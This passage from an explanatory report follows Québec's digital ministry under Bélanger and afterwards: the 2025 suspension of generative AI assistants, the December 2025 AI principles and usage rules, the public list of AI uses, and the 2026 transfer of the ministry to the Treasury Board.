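The ministry went much further on generative AI, first by stopping most new use of it. On 13 March 2025, two weeks after Bélanger's appointment, the chief information officer suspended generative AI assistants. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Foire aux questions* (2025) explains that public bodies had to halt trials and deployments and stop buying licences, except for approved projects. In a separate instruction, the ministry banned assistants from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

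Five days after the suspension began, the ministry held its online event on the age of AI for the general public and government staff. It included about ten talks on subjects such as generative AI and data management. In a statement published by the Cabinet du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, Bélanger said AI raised major challenges but called it revolutionary and unavoidable. He did not mention that most public bodies had just been required to stop experimenting with AI assistants.

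The permanent rules came in December. On the 3rd, Bélanger signed an order replacing the principles for responsible AI that the ministry had issued in June 2024. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025) sets out twelve principles, and it is the clearest record of his official position on AI:

- **Risks:** A public body remains fully responsible for what its AI systems do, even when they act autonomously. People must keep an active role in supervising them and be able to step in or stop them. The order names agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as a particular concern.
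- **Jobs:** Employees must have the support they need, especially where AI will transform their occupations. The order contains no estimate of job losses and no protection against them.
- **Suppliers:** Public bodies must try to depend less on foreign suppliers. Where possible, they must favour Québec or other Canadian companies that host their systems in Québec.

For AI, then, public bodies already had a duty to consider sovereignty when the more general statement left it for a future policy.

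Two days later, Stéphane Le Bouyonnec, the deputy minister and chief information officer, issued instructions based on the principles. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Mesures applicables lors de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) ended the suspension after almost nine months and gave public bodies up to six months to phase in the new measures.

An agency that wants an AI assistant to draft replies to people asking about their benefits, for example, must decide who can authorise the tool, assess the privacy risks, classify the data the assistant will read and train the employees who will use it. It must also test the assistant with questions likely to produce false answers and with requests it should refuse. Qualified staff must supervise the assistant, more closely when more is at stake. Employees may use consumer tools such as the public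 version of ChatGPT only for approved purposes, and never with confidential information.

These rules are fairly demanding. For example, the privacy assessment is compulsory even when a system does not seem to involve personal information. But the instruction sets no penalties, relies on each body to check itself, and allows the chief information officer to exempt a body in special circumstances. It also rests on a power the chief information officer had held since the ministry opened, so the firmest rules of Bélanger's time as minister did not need the new powers he kept asking for.

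### The public list of AI uses

The ministry also publishes a list of AI systems and projects in public bodies, which partly meets the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's request for a public register. The list predates Bélanger. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration* (2024) was published on 8 November 2024, according to its catalogue entry, when Caire was still minister.

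Each project has a status. According to a 2026 catalogue entry from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, "development" covers everything from purchase to testing, and "production" covers deployment and maintenance. A third status means the responsible body could not confirm the information. Public bodies report on their projects through a form, where they state, among other things, whether a system is meant for citizens, businesses or government employees. La Financière agricole du Québec, the province's farm insurance and lending agency, has a copy of the form on its website.

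The list is useful for finding out that a system exists, but parents cannot learn from a system's status whether the dropout project holds their child's data, nor can applicants learn whether AI influenced a decision. Under Bélanger's December principles, public bodies must tell people clearly that they are using AI and explain decisions that concern them, so parents and applicants have to get these answers from the body itself.

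### Caire returns and Bélanger leaves

On 24 September 2025, four weeks after testifying before the Gallant commission, Caire returned to the ministry as Bélanger's parliamentary assistant. The commission had not yet reported its findings, including how much of the blame was his.

According to the National Assembly of Québec, Bélanger gave his last press briefing as minister on 17 February 2026, the day after Gallant published his report. He appeared with the transport minister, Jonatan Julien, and France-Élaine Duranceau, who was then responsible for government administration and efficiency. Christine Fréchette left Bélanger out of the cabinet she formed on 21 April, and by the end of the month he was sitting as an independent.

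## Who has been in charge since Bélanger left, and why is the ministry being dismantled?

On 21 April 2026, Christine Fréchette gave Bélanger's ministry to France-Élaine Duranceau, who was already president of the Treasury Board, rather than to another full-time minister. The ministry kept its name and staff, but for the first time it shared a minister with the Treasury Board, the committee that controls the government's money.

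### Duranceau's months in charge

Enterprise Canada saw the new cabinet as a choice for continuity. The election was less than six months away, and the National Assembly, due back on 5 May, still had to examine the ministries' spending plans. Duranceau knew something about the ministry's troubles because she had joined Bélanger at his last press briefing.

Holding both posts could have solved part of the problem Bélanger complained about, because she led both the ministry that investigated failing projects and the committee that could recommend withholding their funds. There is no sign that she used this position to stop a project. There is also hardly any record of what she said about AI or online services before the election.

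The main AI news of her time in charge was about experiments that began under Caire. On 25 July, L'Écho de Laval published a story by the news agency La Presse Canadienne reporting that the government had abandoned several AI and automation initiatives, including a chatbot for its main website, Quebec.ca. The agency had used an access to information request to obtain the briefing note that Le Bouyonnec, the deputy minister, received in November 2024.

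The note covers three pilot projects that Caire announced in February 2024. Two used automation to process civil servants' insurance forms and the government's billing faster. The third was a generative AI chatbot meant to help people find data sets on the Données Québec portal. It responded slowly and had trouble keeping a conversation fluid and handling complex requests and errors. Officials also found that they could build a generic chatbot quickly with products on the market, but that anything complex or specific took further development, especially with open-source software.

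Duranceau can hardly be blamed for pilots that were in difficulty 17 months before she arrived. But the note was a poor guide to what a government chatbot could do by the summer of 2026, since it described the tools as immature and changing quickly. By then, other public bodies had regained the right to deploy AI assistants under the December 2025 rules.

### What the PQ had promised

The PQ won the election of 5 October, but its promises gave little indication of what it would do with the ministry. Before the vote, the cybersecurity organisation Hackfest compared the parties' commitments. Its *Élection québécoise 2026* concludes that no party had a real cybersecurity plan. Only the CAQ gave a figure for fighting cybercrime, $14 million over four years.

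Only the PQ proposed a dedicated cyberdefence agency, Cyberdéfense Québec, to protect critical infrastructure. The party gave no budget or timetable. Hackfest pointed out that Québec already had the MCN and a government cybersecurity centre, and that the PQ had not explained what the new agency would add. The party also promised more resources for the Commission d'accès à l'information, which oversees privacy and access to government documents.

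The PQ had been more specific about digital sovereignty while in opposition. It objected after Radio-Canada reported that the American company Salesforce was hosting the government's new daycare registration portal. A Québec company had hosted the old one. According to CTV News' *Parti Québécois proposes legislation on provincial digital sovereignty*, the party wanted local companies to host Quebecers' sensitive data and promised a digital sovereignty policy if it won in 2026. Bélanger's February 2026 statement had left such a policy for later, so the PQ took office having promised to go further than he had.

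### Therrien and Nguyen

The new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, presented his cabinet on 21 October. Alain Therrien became president of the Treasury Board and minister responsible for government administration. The Gouvernement du Québec also lists him as minister responsible for community action and deputy government house leader, so digital government is one of his several responsibilities.

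Anne Nguyen, the minister delegate for AI and digital technology, works under him. She had just won her seat in Prévost, in the Laurentides, and is also the minister responsible for that region. During the campaign, Plamondon had praised her expertise in AI, which he considered a major asset as technology transforms every society, according to CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). Neither role gives her a ministry or budget of her own, although the headline says she inherited two ministries.

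Nguyen, a Harvard graduate, was previously AI director at the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the council that produced "Prêt pour l'IA". She is the first minister in charge of the government's computing to come from AI policy. Her background does not commit her to the council's proposals, and she would need the support of several colleagues for the most ambitious one, a framework law that would also bind private companies.

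In an interview on 24 November, she spoke about continuity, foreign AI models, and AI and jobs, but announced no measures. Continuity is the easiest to deliver, because the principles and instructions of December 2025 stay in force until someone replaces them. They cover the other two subjects less fully, with no target for reducing dependence on foreign suppliers and no protection against job losses.

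Nguyen will also have to share many AI questions with other ministers. One example is the project to predict which pupils will drop out. The education ministry, now under Joël Arseneau, uses the data, and the justice minister, Marie-Claude Sarrazin, is responsible for protecting personal information. Nguyen is responsible for AI and Therrien for the Treasury Board, so parents who want the right to opt out may need four ministers to agree.

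### How the staff moved

The reorganisation began with the senior civil service. The Secrétariat aux emplois supérieurs' *Nominations du 21 octobre 2026 du Conseil des ministres* (2026) announced that Julie Blackburn, until then deputy minister of the family, would become secretary of the Treasury Board on 22 October. The secretary is the senior official in the Treasury Board's secretariat, and Blackburn's duties also include government administration, AI and digital technology.

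By 28 October, six of the MCN's assistant deputy ministers had moved to the Treasury Board. The rest of the staff, more than 2,000 people, also came under Therrien's authority. The government did not keep Le Bouyonnec, although his contract had more than a year left.

Radio-Canada first reported the news, and other outlets had reported it by 2 November. Therrien's office confirmed to Radio-Canada that the changes were already in force but would require an amendment to the law, according to 95.7 KYK's *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier ?* (2026). The government promised to introduce a bill later.

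Besides dismantling the MCN, the government folded the tourism ministry, which was a little over 60 years old, into the economic development ministry, as TVA Abitibi-Temiscamingue's *Tourisme régional* (2026) reported. The cabinet appointed an associate deputy minister for tourism there. In the same round of appointments, it made Blackburn responsible for AI and digital technology in addition to her work as secretary.

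### What an order can do and what needs a law

In Québec the cabinet can reassign many government responsibilities by order, as it did with high-speed internet in 2025. Therrien relied on a "section 9" for the new transfer. This is most likely section 9 of the *Loi sur l'exécutif*, the general statute on ministers and their duties, which cabinets commonly cite when they reassign responsibilities.

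However, an order cannot repeal the act that created the MCN. Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Loi édictant la Loi sur le ministère de la Cybersécurité* (2021) establishes the ministry and tasks its minister with coordinating the state's work in cybersecurity and digital technology. Until the National Assembly changes that act, the ministry still exists in law, even though its employees answer to the Treasury Board. News reports that the government had "abolished" it were therefore premature.

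The promised bill could pass quickly. The National Assembly passed the bill that created the ministry five weeks after receiving it on 28 October 2021. But the new bill will have to deal with every provision that gives a power to the MCN's minister or deputy minister, including the rules on computing projects and information security.

### Who is the chief information officer?

The most important of those provisions makes the MCN's deputy minister the government chief information officer. It is unclear who has held that post since Le Bouyonnec left. Blackburn is the obvious candidate because her duties include AI and digital technology, but the Secrétariat aux emplois supérieurs did not give her or anyone else the title on 21 October.

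In March 2025, the chief information officer could suspend AI assistants across the administration with one instruction. If a serious flaw appeared today in an assistant that a dozen public bodies use, someone would presumably sign a similar instruction, and most bodies would presumably obey it. But a body or supplier that wanted to resist could question whether the signer had the legal authority to issue it. The government could remove this doubt by publishing an appointment or a clear delegation of powers, without waiting for the bill.

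### Computing contracts and efficiency

The government says the reorganisation will help it control computing contracts and make the administration more efficient. The argument about contracts is more convincing, because people who understand computing projects can raise concerns before the money is spent if they work at the Treasury Board. Bélanger had also wanted a say in drafting contracts. The Gallant commission wanted a stronger central body too, but it intended the MCN to be that body.

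The SAAQ affair is a good reason to doubt that moving the ministry to the Treasury Board will be enough. In 2020, the chief information officer already worked in the board's secretariat, but nobody made the SAAQ seek the approvals it needed. A bill that only moves the ministry would leave that weakness in place. Adopting the commission's idea of a compulsory written opinion would do more to fix it.

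The reorganisation has been defended as a way to improve efficiency, but Bélanger thinks the government will use it to eliminate positions. Former managers at the ministry also condemned the change, 95.7 KYK reported.

Sébastien D'Astous, the minister delegate for government efficiency, gave some support to Bélanger's suspicion. In an interview reported in *Sébastien D’Astous explique comment il compte «dégraisser» l’État* (Bherer and Gervais, 2026), he promised to trim the state by abolishing some positions, reassigning employees and ending "farfelue" (absurd) paperwork. He said that the PQ had announced cuts during the campaign and that he did not intend to reduce services. He also said he would start with small changes and would not take a chainsaw to the state like Elon Musk. D'Astous was talking about the whole government, so his remarks do not prove that the MCN's staff will lose their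 jobs.

Cuts there could also weaken the government's case on contracts. The ministry already relied heavily on consultants. If it loses employees while its systems still need maintenance, it may have to buy more outside help, and it will have fewer people who can tell whether a supplier is charging too much.

### Cybersecurity and the role of the National Assembly

Steve Waterhouse, a cybersecurity expert, objected that Québec was back where it started ("on est revenu à la case départ", in the headline of his FM93 radio interview; Dupont, 2026, *Démantèlement du ministère en Cybersécurité*). He is about half right. The Treasury Board's secretariat handled computing policy before 2022, but not the shared infrastructure. The PQ has now moved both to the secretariat, so they remain merged, as Caire wanted, but without his ministry.

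Waterhouse also discussed the change on 95.7 KYK, which asked in its headline whether Québec was signalling its vulnerability to hackers around the world. Hackers are unlikely to choose a target because a ministry has closed. A more practical danger is that experienced security staff will leave during the reorganisation, or that public bodies won't know whose instructions to follow in an emergency. The PQ could also have explained how the transfer fits with Cyberdéfense Québec, since the same specialists might have to staff both.

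Étienne Grandmont, of the opposition party Québec solidaire, accused the PQ of flouting principles. The government moved the staff before legislating, so the National Assembly, which created the ministry unanimously, will debate whether to close it after its employees have gone. Therrien's office did not dispute the need for a law but said the changes could take effect before one passed. D'Astous expects the Assembly to support his wider programme because, he told Bherer and Gervais, nobody can oppose efficiency when a government presents it well, though the opposition parties had just reacted strongly against the first large example.
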